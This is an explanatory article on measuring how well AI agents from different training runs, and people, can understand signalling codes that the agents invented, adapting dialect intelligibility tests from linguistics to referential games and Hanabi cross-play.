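# Mutual-intelligibility tests for signalling codes learned by AI agents

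## How agents come to have a code, and who might read it

Mutual intelligibility is a notion from the study of dialects. Two varieties (a neutral word for dialects and languages alike) are mutually intelligible when speakers of each understand speakers of the other, and linguists have tests that measure how well they do. Artificial agents can have varieties too. When several agents share a task and a channel for signals, and learn by reinforcement learning (trying things out and repeating what brings reward), they often start using the signals to coordinate, although nobody has told them what any signal stands for. Their code is the mapping between signals and meanings that they settle on. Research on such codes is called emergent communication or emergent language, and most of it is recent. Of the 181 papers that Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed in *Emergent Language* (2024),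 all but 23 date from 2019 or later.

The agents that made a code generally communicate well with it among themselves, but that doesn't mean anyone else can understand it. Watching a very small code form helps show why.

### A code from reward alone

Much of this work descends from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 to explain how signals could get their meaning by convention. As *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes it, the sender observes a state of the world that the receiver cannot see and picks a signal. The receiver observes the signal and picks an act. Both get a payoff, usually one unit if the act fits the state and nothing otherwise.

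A simple learning rule for this game makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward it has brought so far. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran it with urns. In a game with three states (A, B and C), three signals (0, 1 and 2) and three acts, one to fit each state, the sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball per signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball per act. To choose, an agent draws a ball at random from the urn that applies. Both agents then put their ball back, adding another of the same kind only after a success.

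At the start both agents choose at random, so the pair succeeds one time in three. Suppose the first state is A, the sender draws signal 1, and the receiver draws act A. After this success, the sender's urn for A holds two balls for signal 1 and one for each other signal, and the receiver's urn for signal 1 holds two balls for act A and one for each other act. If A comes up again, the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/2 through signal 1, plus 1/4 × 1/3 through each other signal, for a total of 5/12, up from 4/12. In states B and C the chance falls from 12/36 to 11/36, because the receiver is now more likely to respond to signal 1 with act A. Averaged over the three states, the chance of success rises slightly, from 36/108 to 37/108, and signals 0 and 2 now work a little better than signal 1 for B and C. If the sender had drawn signal 2 on that first play, the same arithmetic would have favoured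 signal 2, so early chance influences which code the pair learns, and reward reinforces it.

In one of Barrett's runs (each a complete training from its own random start), the sender's urn for A held 333,688 balls for signal 1 after a million plays, and five for the other two signals combined. Signal 2 had come to stand for B and signal 0 for C, and the pair had succeeded on 99.9% of plays.

The task does not favour that outcome. A can take any of the three signals, B either of the remaining two, and C the last, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 one-to-one codes. All six earn full reward, and Barrett reports that all of them occur. In general, N states and N signals allow N! perfect codes, as Shearer (2025) notes in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*. For ten states, that is more than 3.6 million codes.

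Pairs that learn from reward do not always reach a perfect code. In 9.6% of Barrett's three-state runs, the pair stalled at a success rate of about two thirds. In one of these runs, the sender used signals 0 and 2 interchangeably for A, and signal 1 for both B and C. On receiving signal 1, the receiver chose act B about 62% of the time and act C otherwise. This split does not affect the success rate, because whatever the receiver gains in state B it loses in state C, and neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Hu and colleagues proved that under this rule the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but that the pair can end up with a flawed code of this kind. Such codes are more common in larger games. With eight states, 59% of Barrett's runs were still below a success rate of 0.8 after a million plays.

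The code is arbitrary only if the signals are interchangeable. If some signals take more effort to send than others, and some states come up more often than others, the best code assigns the easiest signal to the most common state, the next easiest to the next most common, and so on. Two pairs of agents that have never met could in principle arrive at the same code this way. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) relies on these two conditions to get agents from separate runs to coordinate at the first attempt. Drawings are also a partial exception, because a drawing can resemble what it stands for. But studies of emergent communication typically give agents abstract symbols that take no effort to send, so the argument from the six codes applies to them.

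### The referential game

Current experiments mostly replace the urns with neural networks and the bare states with pictures or descriptions of objects. In the most common set-up, the referential game, the sender sees a target and sends a message, and the receiver must pick the target out of several candidates. The wrong candidates are called distractors. Peters and colleagues explain that a designer must choose how many distractors to use, whether the sender sees any of them, and whether the receiver gets the exact item the sender saw or only a similar one, such as another photograph of a dog. In a variant, the reconstruction game, the receiver gets no candidates and must rebuild the item from the message.

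In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a sender looked at worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid, then sent eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two, which allows about a trillion different messages. The receiver saw only the symbols and a new grid, to which it had to apply the rule. When the sender learned from reward alone, with easy and hard rules mixed from the beginning, it tended to drift towards sending the same message whatever it saw. This is an extreme case of the stalled urn run. Once messages carry no information, the receiver learns to ignore them, and changing the message no longer affects the reward. Starting with single operations and adding longer rules later prevented this.

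The networks retain the code they learned in training. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, distinguish this from being able to work out a code with a new partner, a skill that agents trained only with each other typically do not acquire.

### Five possible readers

The training partner is the only reader sure to have learned the code as it formed. The partner score measures success between agents that trained together.

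A second possible reader is the agent itself. An agent may not understand its own messages, because in many models it learns to send and to receive separately. Suppose agents X and Y take turns. X's sending has to match Y's receiving, and Y's sending has to match X's receiving, but the reward doesn't depend on whether X's sending matches X's own receiving. The two could use one of the six codes in one direction and a different one in the other, score perfectly both ways, and still fail on their own messages. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) includes the ability to understand one's own utterances among the desirable properties that are hard to build into this kind of training.

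Agents from another run, with the same design and task but a different random start, might also read the code. Cope and Schoots expect them to succeed only if they have learned the same code by chance. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) reports how far success drops in a referential game where the messages are line sketches of handwritten digits. Agents that trained alone, each sending to its own receiving half, reached a success rate of 0.95. Receivers from other runs reached 0.229 on the same agents' sketches, where guessing among the ten candidates gives 0.1. They presumably did slightly better than guessing because the sketches resemble the digits, which abstract symbols would not.

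Agents of another design are even less like the original agents, since they may differ in architecture or training method. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents that had different random starts or training methods in two games, and found the results across methods "particularly bad".

People share neither the agents' training nor their way of processing a picture. Peters and colleagues warn that encouraging communication alone can produce "simple gibberish" that helps with the task, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) reports that there has been little research on how to interpret agents' messages to each other. A code that many agents can read may still be unclear to people. When Kim trained groups of 256 agents, agents from other groups read their sketches with a success rate of 0.898,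 yet the sketches stayed "highly abstract to the human eye". That description is Kim's own impression, not the result of a test with human readers, but it is a reason to consider people separately from agents.

A high partner score does not show how any of the other four will fare, because payoff depends on the state and the act, not on the signal. Relabelling the signals in the same way for sender and receiver leaves every payoff unchanged. A pair with a perfect score may therefore be using any of the six codes, and a stranger's success depends entirely on which one. The receiver from Barrett's successful run, for example, learned 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. It would always be right with a sender from a run that reached the same code, right only in state A with a sender that had swapped the signals for B and C, and never right with one that used 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Its average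 over all six codes is one in three, the same as guessing. Training the original pair further would not help, because it only reinforces the code they have.

A high partner score shows that the messages contain enough information for some reader to do the task. Intelligibility concerns whether a given reader can use that information.

### What intelligibility is, and two things it is not

Intelligibility is how well a listener recovers what a message in another variety conveys. It comes in degrees and has a direction, since X may follow Y better than Y follows X. Gooskens and van Heuven (2021), in *Mutual Intelligibility*, stress that it depends jointly on a particular speaker and a particular listener, so a code is intelligible only relative to someone. They use the word more narrowly, for recognising the words of an utterance in the right order, and reserve "comprehensibility" for grasping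 what the speaker means. Some applied linguists divide the two terms differently. For agents the broader sense seems more useful, because their symbols usually arrive intact but it is less certain that the receiver can use them.

Intelligibility and structure are different properties of a code. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Researchers often look for this property because human languages have it, but the receiver of a structured code may not use the structure. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, discusses a game in which two senders describe a professor's clothes, one signalling dress or suit and the other red or blue. The standard receiver learns each pair of signals as a single label. If it loses the colour signal, it can no longer tell whether the professor is wearing a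 dress or a suit, although the other signal still carries that information.

A new receiver can also learn a code that has little compositional structure. Capone found very little in the code that reward produced: the message for a pair of operations contained the name of one of its components in 4% of cases, against about 1% by chance. Yet a fresh receiver trained on the finished sender's messages solved 11 to 12% of three-step rules that were new to it, not far below the original receivers' 15.8%. Shuffling the messages reduced the figure to 0.4%. The fresh receiver needed a good deal of practice, so this result doesn't show that it could understand the code at first meeting. Statistical likeness to human language is no better a guide to whether a receiver will understand a code. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) looks for codes whose messages make good practice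 material for models that will later learn human languages, and a code could do that well even if no listener understood it. In the three-state game, all six codes have exactly the same structure, but a receiver that has learned one of them will still misread the other five.

Intelligibility is also distinct from truth. In one test that Gooskens and van Heuven describe, listeners judge whether sentences such as "Most human babies are heavier than a full-grown elephant" are true. A listener who marks that sentence false has understood it. In the Lewis game, both agents get the same payoff, so the sender gains nothing by misleading its partner. But Peters and colleagues note that lies may come into use where agents partly compete. Such a lie would work only on a receiver that understood it, so a good intelligibility score is not evidence of honesty.

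A code can also be incomplete. In Barrett's stalled run, signal 1 amounts to "B or C", so a receiver that understands it fully will still choose the wrong act half the time. A stranger's low score can therefore come from missing information in the message or from the listener's failure to interpret it, and testers need to check the partner score as well before concluding that the listener is at fault.

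There are practical reasons to want readable codes. Van Eecke and Beuls foresee trouble when agents have to deal with people, or with other agents that run on different hardware or software or are controlled by someone else. Peters and colleagues name communication between agents and humans as a fundamental goal of the field, and a person who works in a team with agents will need to follow at least some of what they tell each other. Anyone overseeing a group of agents would also like to know what they tell each other, and a log of symbols is of little use to someone who cannot read it. All of these people need to know how readable a code is, and to whom. Dialect researchers have faced much the same problem with human speech since the 1950s, and one of their methods is to give listeners a task that they can do only if they have understood. Can tests of that kind measure the readability of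 a code that agents invented for themselves?

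## How dialect researchers test comprehension

Linguists who worked on the indigenous languages of North America developed the first tests of this kind. Voegelin and Harris (1951), Hickerson, Turner and Hickerson (1952) and Pierce (1952) tested how well speakers of one variety could follow another, for instance among the Iroquois and Algonquian languages. They played recordings to speakers and checked what the speakers had understood. The literature calls this approach "test the informant", and calls asking people how much they understand "ask the informant".

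Gooskens (2013) points out in *Experimental Methods for Measuring Intelligibility of Closely Related Language Varieties* that playing recordings suits researchers who do not speak the varieties themselves. Anyone testing a code that agents have invented is in the same position.

### Recorded-text testing

The method became known as recorded-text testing, and *Dialect Intelligibility Testing* (Casad, 1974) sets out its steps in detail. To test how well people in village B understand the speech of village A, a researcher records someone from A telling a short story and writes questions that together cover all of it. The questions are in B's own speech, so a wrong answer suggests that the listener misunderstood the story rather than the question. In the standard form, each question comes directly after the passage that answers it, so listeners don't have to remember the whole story.

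Before anyone from B takes the test, the researcher tries the questions on people who have not heard the story. A question they can answer from logic or general knowledge is no use. People from A then take the test in their own variety. If they get a question wrong, the fault is probably in the question or the recording, since they understand the speech. Listeners from B then hear the story and answer the questions, and their average percentage of correct answers is the score for how well B understands A. Testing how well A understands B requires a recording from B and questions in A's speech.

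*Methods for measuring intelligibility* (2024), a chapter of Gooskens's book on the subject, describes a test by Delsing and Lundin Åkesson (2005). They played Scandinavian listeners a news item about a kangaroo on the loose in Copenhagen and asked how long it had been free. "2 months" earned two points and "1 to 2 months" earned one. Another item was about counting frogs. The word for "frog" is *frø* in Danish, *frosk* in Norwegian and *groda* in Swedish. Listeners who did not know this one word in the neighbouring language could not answer any of the questions, so their scores made the language look harder to understand than it was.

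Questions have other drawbacks. Kluge (2006) objected that listeners can often infer the answer from the question, and that quizzing people this way is inappropriate in many societies. Researchers can instead have listeners retell the story in their own language, one or two sentences at a time, and count the core elements they include. In Kluge's example, a man pulls in his net without seeing a crocodile asleep in the water under a sago tree. The elements are that he pulled in the net, that he did not see the crocodile, and that the crocodile was in the water under the tree. A retelling that includes all of them scores three points, whatever its wording.

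Yang (2012) used retelling to compare 18 villages in Yunnan, China, where people speak varieties of Lalo. For each story, eight native listeners first heard it in their own variety and retold it. Yang then scored outsiders only on elements that all eight had mentioned, so outsiders lost no points for omitting details that a native listener might also leave out.

With either version, researchers usually use a different story for each variety. Yoder (2017) analysed 25 papers that used recorded-text testing and showed that the choice of story matters enough to lead to wrong conclusions. If one village supplies an easy story and the next a hard one, the difference in difficulty will look like a difference between their varieties.

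### Functional tests and judged intelligibility

In a functional test such as recorded-text testing, listeners show their understanding by doing something the researcher can mark right or wrong. Judged intelligibility is the listeners' own rating of how well they understand. Haugen (1966), for example, sent a questionnaire to 300 people each in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. In one question, he asked how well they had understood the first speaker they met from a neighbouring country, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "understood everything".

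A questionnaire is cheap and needs no recordings, but respondents may never have heard the language, or may answer according to how they feel about its speakers. Researchers can deal with the first problem, but not the second, by playing a sample before they ask for a rating. They call the result perceived intelligibility if respondents heard a sample and estimated intelligibility if they did not.

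Functional tests can use single words, sentences or longer texts. *Measuring cross-linguistic intelligibility in the Germanic, Romance and Slavic language groups* (Gooskens and van Heuven, 2017) uses three tests that place different demands on the listener.

In the word translation test, participants hear or read a word and type its equivalent in their own language. If the word means "eye", the right answer for a Dutch participant is *oog*. *Oof* also counts as correct, because it is only one letter out and is not a Dutch word. *Oor* is also one letter out, but it counts as wrong because it means "ear".

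A cloze test removes words from a text, and participants have to restore them. Van Bezooijen and Gooskens (2005) gave Dutch readers an Afrikaans article about a woman whose internet date had described himself as "____, blond en atleties". The missing word was *lank* ("tall"), which readers had to pick from a list of twenty. In the 2017 study, each text had twelve gaps, and participants chose from twelve words on the screen. In the spoken version, a beep replaced each missing word. Participants could see a translation of any listed word by moving the mouse over it. Without the translations, someone who fully understood the text might still fail because they didn't know the answer word.

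Picture-to-text matching tests only whether participants understood the gist. After a passage about driving in winter, participants chose between pictures of a car in winter, a car in summer, a plane in winter and a plane in summer, and got a mark only for choosing the first. Apart from the length of the message, this is a referential game with three distractors.

### Sixteen languages and seventy pairs

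Gooskens and van Heuven tested comprehension between 16 national languages of the European Union (five Germanic, five Romance and six Slavic), pairing languages only within the same family. Danes listening to Swedish and Swedes listening to Danish count as separate pairs, so the families contribute 20, 20 and 30 pairs, 70 in total. Each of the three tests had a spoken and a written version, which makes six functional tests.

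The results come from 13,566 people aged 18 to 33, most of them current or former university students, who took part online. Each person did one test in one foreign language and rated their understanding of that language on a five-point scale before and after the test. The cloze and picture tests used the same four texts in every language, translated from English, which avoids the problem of unequal village stories.

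In the results below, the means combine the spoken and written versions. The standard deviation measures how widely the 70 pairs' scores spread around the mean. The last two columns give the correlation between scores and the ratings participants gave after the test, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation, spoken / written | Correlation with ratings across the 70 pairs, spoken / written | Correlation with ratings across individuals, spoken / written |
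|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word translation | 54% | 17.4 / 16.6 | .78 / .85 | .57 / .65 |
| Cloze | 41% | 25.4 / 27.8 | .99 / .95 | .86 / .76 |
| Picture-to-text | 71% | 16.1 / 18.5 | .79 / .76 | .40 / .37 |

For the first two means, Gooskens and van Heuven give 41% for words and 54% for the cloze test, but they almost certainly swapped the labels. In the same part of the paper, they call the cloze test the hardest of the three and describe its scores as close to participants' own ratings, which averaged about 34 to 35%. *Introducing the project Mutual Intelligibility between Closely Related Languages (MICReLa)* (2024), Gooskens's account of the same project, reports similarly low spoken cloze scores, averaging 40% for the Germanic pairs, 37% for the Romance and 28% for the Slavic, or about 34% overall.

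The cloze test also distinguished best between language pairs. Its scores ranged from almost zero, for instance when English participants were tested on other Germanic languages, to almost 100%, when Slovaks were tested on Czech. The picture test was too easy for some groups, so their scores clustered near the maximum.

Reading was generally easier than listening. Participants did better on the written cloze test in 65 of the 70 pairs, and on written words in 59. This is probably because spelling often preserves an older stage of a language, when it was more similar to its relatives. A Dutch reader may well connect Danish *brød* with Dutch *brood* ("bread"), but the Danish pronunciation hides the resemblance. Intelligibility therefore depends on the form of the message, even when the text and the people are the same.

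Across the 70 pairs, the spoken word and cloze tests correlated at .73, the cloze and picture tests at .71, and the word and picture tests at .63. The written versions correlated at .79, .77 and .68, respectively. The picture test agreed with the cloze test almost as well as the word test did, although Gooskens and van Heuven conclude that it fits poorly with the other two. None of these correlations is especially high. Two measures that correlate at .73 share only about half their variation (.73 squared), so a researcher could estimate a pair's cloze score from its word score, but the estimate could be far off.

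Participants' ratings followed the cloze scores much more closely. The correlation with the spoken cloze test was .99 for ratings given after the test and .97 for ratings given before participants had heard any of the recording. These results seem to suggest that researchers could ask participants for ratings instead of testing them.

There are several reasons to be careful with these ratings. Many participants already knew the language they were rating, sometimes from school, and their ratings may have reflected common beliefs about which languages are alike. People who had given one rating may have stuck to it. Among Chinese dialects, Tang and van Heuven (2009) found correlations of only .77 to .82 between judgements and functional tests, which leaves between a third and two fifths of the variation unexplained. The correlation of .99 is between group averages, in which individual differences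 cancel out. For individuals, the correlation between ratings and scores was .86 on the spoken cloze test and about .4 on the picture test, which gave each person few chances to score and so measures individuals only roughly.

Gooskens and van Heuven still recommend functional testing because they do not know how much attitudes distort judgements. Their result shows that young Europeans, as a group, have a good sense of how well they understand related languages, but it is weak evidence that people could rate a variety they had never encountered.

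### What a percentage means

Comprehension scores depend on the task used to measure them, so a score of 70% does not mean that listeners understand 70% of the language. *Methods for measuring intelligibility* describes a study by Doetjes (2007) that showed this by testing Danish high-school pupils on a single Swedish text. A different but comparable group did each of six tasks: true/false questions, multiple-choice questions, open questions, word translation, a long summary and a short summary. The average score was 93.0% on the true/false questions and 66.2% on the short summaries.

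Guessing explains some of this gap, since pupils who guess on true/false questions get about half right on average. But if pupils either knew an answer or guessed blindly, 93% correct would mean that they knew 86%, which is still about 20 points above the score for the summaries. Summaries also depend on what pupils remember and think worth mentioning. Both numbers are legitimate measures of how well Danes understand Swedish, but neither is definitive.

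Researchers should not compare scores from different tests. Delsing (2007) compared the results of the kangaroo and frog study with those of Maurud (1976) and concluded that Scandinavians' understanding of each other's languages seemed to have declined over 30 years. The decline may be real, but the two studies used different methods and materials, which alone could have produced the drop.

Reusing a test makes its scores much more informative because they can be compared with earlier results. *Conclusions and next steps*, the last chapter of Gooskens's book, describes how Härmävaara and Gooskens (2019) used the word test from the 16-language project for Finnish and Estonian. The scores in the two directions were 61.3% and 44.6%. The chapter compares these with the results for the 70 earlier pairs, of which only 21% did better than the higher score and 59% did better than the lower one.

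### Asymmetry

The Finnish and Estonian scores also show that speakers of two varieties may not understand each other equally well. Portuguese speakers follow Spanish more easily than Spanish speakers follow Portuguese. The best-known case is Danish and Swedish, where Danes understand spoken Swedish better than Swedes understand spoken Danish in most studies.

Danes understand Swedish better than Swedes understand Danish. The usual explanation is that Danes tend to have more contact with Swedish, and warmer feelings towards it, than Swedes have with Danish. Another possibility is that Danish is simply unclear, even to Danes. Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues (2010) tested both ideas by having Danes and Swedes translate sentences from each other's spontaneous speech. The asymmetry appeared even after they had allowed for differences in familiarity. In a separate task, the same listeners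 heard their own language through heavy noise that decreased in steps. Danes coped with Danish as well as Swedes coped with Swedish, so Danish is difficult for Swedes but not harder in itself.

Spelling may partly explain why Danes understand spoken Swedish better than Swedes understand spoken Danish. Spoken Swedish is close to written Danish, and Schüppert and colleagues (2022) showed that Danes can use their knowledge of Danish spelling to decode Swedish speech. Preschool children, who mostly cannot read, do not seem to have this advantage. When Schüppert and Gooskens asked them to point to the picture that matched a word in the other language, Danish children scored 63% and Swedish children 65%. This fits the spelling explanation, but small children have also had less contact with the neighbouring language and less time to form opinions about it, so the result does not rule out a social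 explanation.

Dutch adults often understand German better than German adults understand Dutch, but many of them learned German at school. *Mutual intelligibility of Dutch-German cognates by children* (2015) therefore reports on Dutch and German children aged 9 to 12 who knew neither the other language nor a related dialect, and who had equally positive attitudes towards the other language. The children translated common nouns that are cognates, or words with a shared origin. One fully bilingual speaker had recorded the words in both languages. Dutch children translated 50.2% of the German words correctly, and German children 41.9% of the Dutch words.

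With schooling, attitude and the speaker's voice ruled out, the difference must come from the languages. The researchers examined the 16 word pairs with the largest asymmetries and found that competing words played a major role, along with details of pronunciation. Listeners tend to match an unfamiliar word with the most similar word in their own language. If an unrelated German word sounds closer to the Dutch word than its true counterpart does, German children will be misled, while Dutch children who hear the German counterpart may have no such competitor to distract them. Asymmetry can therefore arise between listeners who have had no contact, just from which similar-sounding words each language has.

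### Rules for a sound test

A low score is hard to interpret unless native listeners have taken the same test. Gooskens recommends including them as a control group and warns that even they will usually make some mistakes. If natives score 80%, an outsider's 60% is better than it looks. The 16-language study had no native control group because its designers assumed that natives would score close to the maximum. That assumption was probably safe for the cloze test, since some foreign groups scored almost that high, but it would be a poor one for a test with unclear recordings or badly written questions.

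Speakers differ in how clearly they talk, so results from a single speaker may reflect that person rather than the language variety. The 16-language project recorded six women for each language, asked native listeners how suitable each would be to present the television news, and used the four rated highest. Averaging over several speakers reduces the effect of individual differences, though choosing the clearest ones may make a language seem easier to understand than it is in everyday speech. When comparing only two languages, researchers can have a bilingual speaker record both, as in the study of Dutch and German children.

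To measure inherent intelligibility, which comes from similarity between varieties, researchers should test listeners who are new to the variety. Understanding that comes from earlier exposure is called acquired intelligibility, and a test score alone does not separate the two. Researchers usually use a questionnaire about schooling and contact to find naive listeners, and there may be few of them. In the 16-language project, every Dutch participant had learned English at school. *Introducing the project Mutual Intelligibility between Closely Related Languages (MICReLa)* reports enough listeners for only 57 of the 70 pairs after excluding people who had studied the test language or had more than slight exposure to it.

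Listeners can also learn from the test itself. Someone who has just heard Danish *træ* ("tree") is more likely to recognise Swedish *träd*. But a fair comparison of languages needs the same material in each, so researchers rotate the texts across groups of listeners. With four texts and four languages, the first group hears text 1 in language A, text 2 in B, text 3 in C and text 4 in D. The second group hears text 2 in A, text 3 in B, and so on. After four groups, every text has appeared in every language, and nobody has heard the same text twice.

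Researchers need to account for guessing whenever listeners choose from a list. Random guessing scores 50% on true/false questions, 25% with four pictures and about 8% with twelve cloze words. The cloze figure may be higher in practice, because a listener who can tell from the grammar that a noun is missing has only four nouns to choose from. The calculation used above for the true/false questions would reduce the average picture score from 71% to about 61%, much closer to the 54% for word translation. Guessing rarely helps when listeners type a translation, but a person then has to check many of the answers.

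A test can also be too easy to show differences between listeners clearly. In the picture-pointing study, adults scored around 90% on the task that had separated the preschoolers quite well. Researchers can make the task harder by adding noise, speeding up the speech or setting a time limit, but if it is too hard, everyone scores near the bottom and differences are again hard to see. Researchers can also measure response times, assuming that people answer faster when they understand more easily.

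Relying on a single test is risky. Čéplö and colleagues (2016) gave speakers of Maltese, Tunisian Arabic and Libyan Arabic a word classification task, a sentence translation task and a set of comprehension questions. The correlations between the three were very low, and some were negative. The better agreement among the European tests may therefore not hold everywhere, and a second task could reverse a conclusion drawn from one.

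All of these tests also prevent people from asking what the other person meant, as they constantly do in conversation. Van Mulken and Hendriks (2015) gave pairs of Dutch and German speakers two versions of a picture and had them find ten differences through online chat. *Methods for measuring intelligibility* reports that the pairs were more effective when each person wrote in their own language than when both used English. By contrast, German participants in the 16-language project scored only 31% on the spoken Dutch cloze test. The chance to ask questions probably helped the pairs, but writing is also easier to follow than speech, and many Dutch people know some German.

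## Testing agents on messages from strangers

A referential game is already a functional test, and agents are easier to test than people. Agents trained in separate runs have had no exposure to each other's signals, so a tester doesn't need a questionnaire to find naive listeners. Freezing an agent's network stops the agent from learning during the test, so the tester can reuse the same items without rotating them. Testing every receiver on every sender takes only computing time.

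### Three dialect tests for agents

The word translation test becomes a single-signal test, in which the receiver gets one signal and must pick its meaning. If a code has one signal per meaning, as in the urn game, the test is the same as the game, and several research groups have run it on learned codes. It is less useful for longer messages, because a symbol may mean nothing on its own. A stranger's low score would then be hard to interpret unless the sender's own partner did well on the same isolated symbols.

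To adapt the cloze test for agents, the tester masks one symbol in a message and asks the receiver either to restore it or to do the original task without it. The receiver can only restore the symbol if it has some clue to what is missing. If the first symbol gives an object's colour and the second its shape, the second gives no clue to the first, so the tester would also have to show the receiver the object. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) is the closest published work. It measures how robust a code is by comparing how well agents play a Lewis game with and without noise in their messages, including kinds of noise that are new to them. Nobody appears to have tried either version of the masked-message test on strangers.

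The picture test can be adapted for agents as a referential game in which the tester chooses the distractors. In the test about driving in winter, each wrong choice showed whether the listener had missed the season, the vehicle or both. A tester could do the same for agents by making a red circle the target and using a red square, a blue circle and a blue square as distractors. A stranger that chose the two red shapes equally often, and never a blue one, would have understood the colour but not the shape. Many researchers have tested strangers with referential games, and Kim also varied the number of candidates, but no one seems to have chosen distractors to find out which part of a message a stranger understands.

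### The intelligibility matrix

An intelligibility matrix records the results of testing every receiver on every sender. Let U_ij be the accuracy of receiver j on messages from sender i. The diagonal contains the partner scores, since sender i and receiver i come from the same run. The other cells contain cross-play scores, which measure success between agents from separate runs. Many papers call the partner score "self-play", and *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) uses "cross-play" differently, for training with partners drawn at random from a single population.

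With ten candidates, the matrix for two runs might look like this:

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Sender B | 0.28 | 0.91 |

Some of these right answers are lucky guesses. If c is the chance level, meaning the accuracy of a receiver that ignores the message, the corrected score is

(U_ij − c) / (1 − c)

This correction, also used for true/false questions, gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect understanding. Here c is 0.1, so B's corrected score on A's messages is 0.45/0.9 = 0.50, and A's on B's messages is 0.18/0.9 = 0.20. The partner score becomes 0.81/0.9 = 0.90.

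Even the partner makes mistakes, just as native listeners do. The score relative to the partner score is

(U_ij − c) / (U_ii − c)

which is 0.45/0.81 = 0.56 from A to B and 0.18/0.81 = 0.22 from B to A. In other words, B gets a little over half as much out of A's messages as A's own partner does. The asymmetry is U_ij − U_ji, or 0.27 before correction and 0.30 after it.

Strangers can have a low raw score but a high relative score. Kim also had agents sketch small colour photographs, which is harder than sketching digits. With ten candidates, strangers from groups of 64 scored only 0.460, but Kim had stopped training when partners reached 0.60. Subtracting the chance score of 0.10 from both gives a relative score of 0.36/0.50 = 0.72, so strangers understood most of what partners did.

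A corrected score can be negative. In the three-state game, a receiver that misinterprets every signal has an accuracy of 0 and a corrected score of −0.5, which is worse than if it ignored the messages. If some meanings are more common than others, c should be the share of the most common meaning, because a receiver can reach that accuracy by always giving that answer.

The whole matrix is worth examining as well as its average. Suppose ten runs fall into two groups of five, with perfect understanding within each group and guessing between them. Of the 90 cross-play cells, 40 contain 1.0 and 50 contain 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The average would be the same if every pair of runs scored 0.5.

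### What strangers score by luck

Strangers in the three-state game interpret one message in three correctly on average, and a similar result holds for codes of any size. Suppose each run is equally likely to settle on any of the n! codes that match n meanings one-to-one with n signals. The sender's signal for a given meaning is then equally likely to stand for each of the n meanings in a stranger's code, so the stranger interprets it correctly with probability 1/n. Summed over all n meanings, the two codes agree on one meaning on average, however large n is. If the meanings are equally common, the expected accuracy is therefore 1/n.

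For n = 3 and a receiver with a fixed code, the sender's six possible codes give this distribution:

| Meanings the codes agree on | Number of codes | Accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

Agreement on exactly two is impossible, because the third would then have to match too. A tester who tried only one pair would have a one-in-six chance of finding perfect understanding and a one-in-three chance of finding none.

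The standard deviation of the accuracy is also 1/n, or 0.33 here. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and averaging over those pairs reduces the uncertainty (the standard error) to about 0.05, so in theory ten runs would be enough. In practice some runs produce worse codes than others, and one bad sender lowers the score of every pair it belongs to, so a tester needs more runs than this calculation suggests.

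Testing both directions adds no information if all the codes are one-to-one, because two codes that agree on a meaning agree on it in both directions. The results can differ only if at least one code isn't one-to-one. For example, B's sender might alternate between two signals for each meaning, while A's sender always uses the same one of those two. B would then understand A perfectly, but A would understand only half of B's messages, apart from lucky guesses.

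### Breaking the tie

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* why a better learning rule would not raise the average above 1/n. If signals carry no penalty and are interchangeable, a rule that relies only on the game cannot treat signal 1 differently from signal 2, so over many runs it must produce all n! codes equally often. Two designers could agree beforehand to assign the signals in numerical order, or to start training from the same random numbers, but then the convention would come from the designers.

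In one example game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both get a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are all alike, they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn the full point. Strangers who have each settled on one of those nine in separate training match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

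The Other-Play training method leads agents to choices like this. In every episode, it randomly relabels the game's interchangeable parts, separately for each agent, so agents gain little from a convention that depends on particular labels. In the lever game, agents from separate runs all chose the 0.9 lever.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues then tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, give hints about colour or number, and can score at most 25 points. The team trained twelve agents per method (four network designs with three random starts each) and had every pair play 10,000 games. With ordinary training, agents scored 23.97 with their partners and 2.52 with strangers. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a stranger took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffled the colours during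 training, since they are interchangeable, and the score with strangers rose to 15.32. Also training agents to predict which cards were playable raised that score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

These numbers depend heavily on which agents play together. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten agents with the same base method. Pairs of strangers averaged 14.12, compared with 2.52 in the earlier team's test. Adding Other-Play reduced the average to 11.35. Network design may explain part of the difference between the teams' results, because Hu, Lerer and colleagues also mention an ordinary agent that scored 20.99 with strangers that differed from it only in their random start. Across 900 pairings of agents from three methods, Yu and colleagues found that scores rose almost linearly with how often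 the stranger made the same move as the agent's usual partner (correlations of 0.87 to 0.91).

Hanabi hints also have a literal meaning, since a hint of "blue" points out the blue cards. This gives strangers a starting point that they lack when the symbols have no initial meaning. If Other-Play shuffles such symbols in every episode, a single message carries no information.

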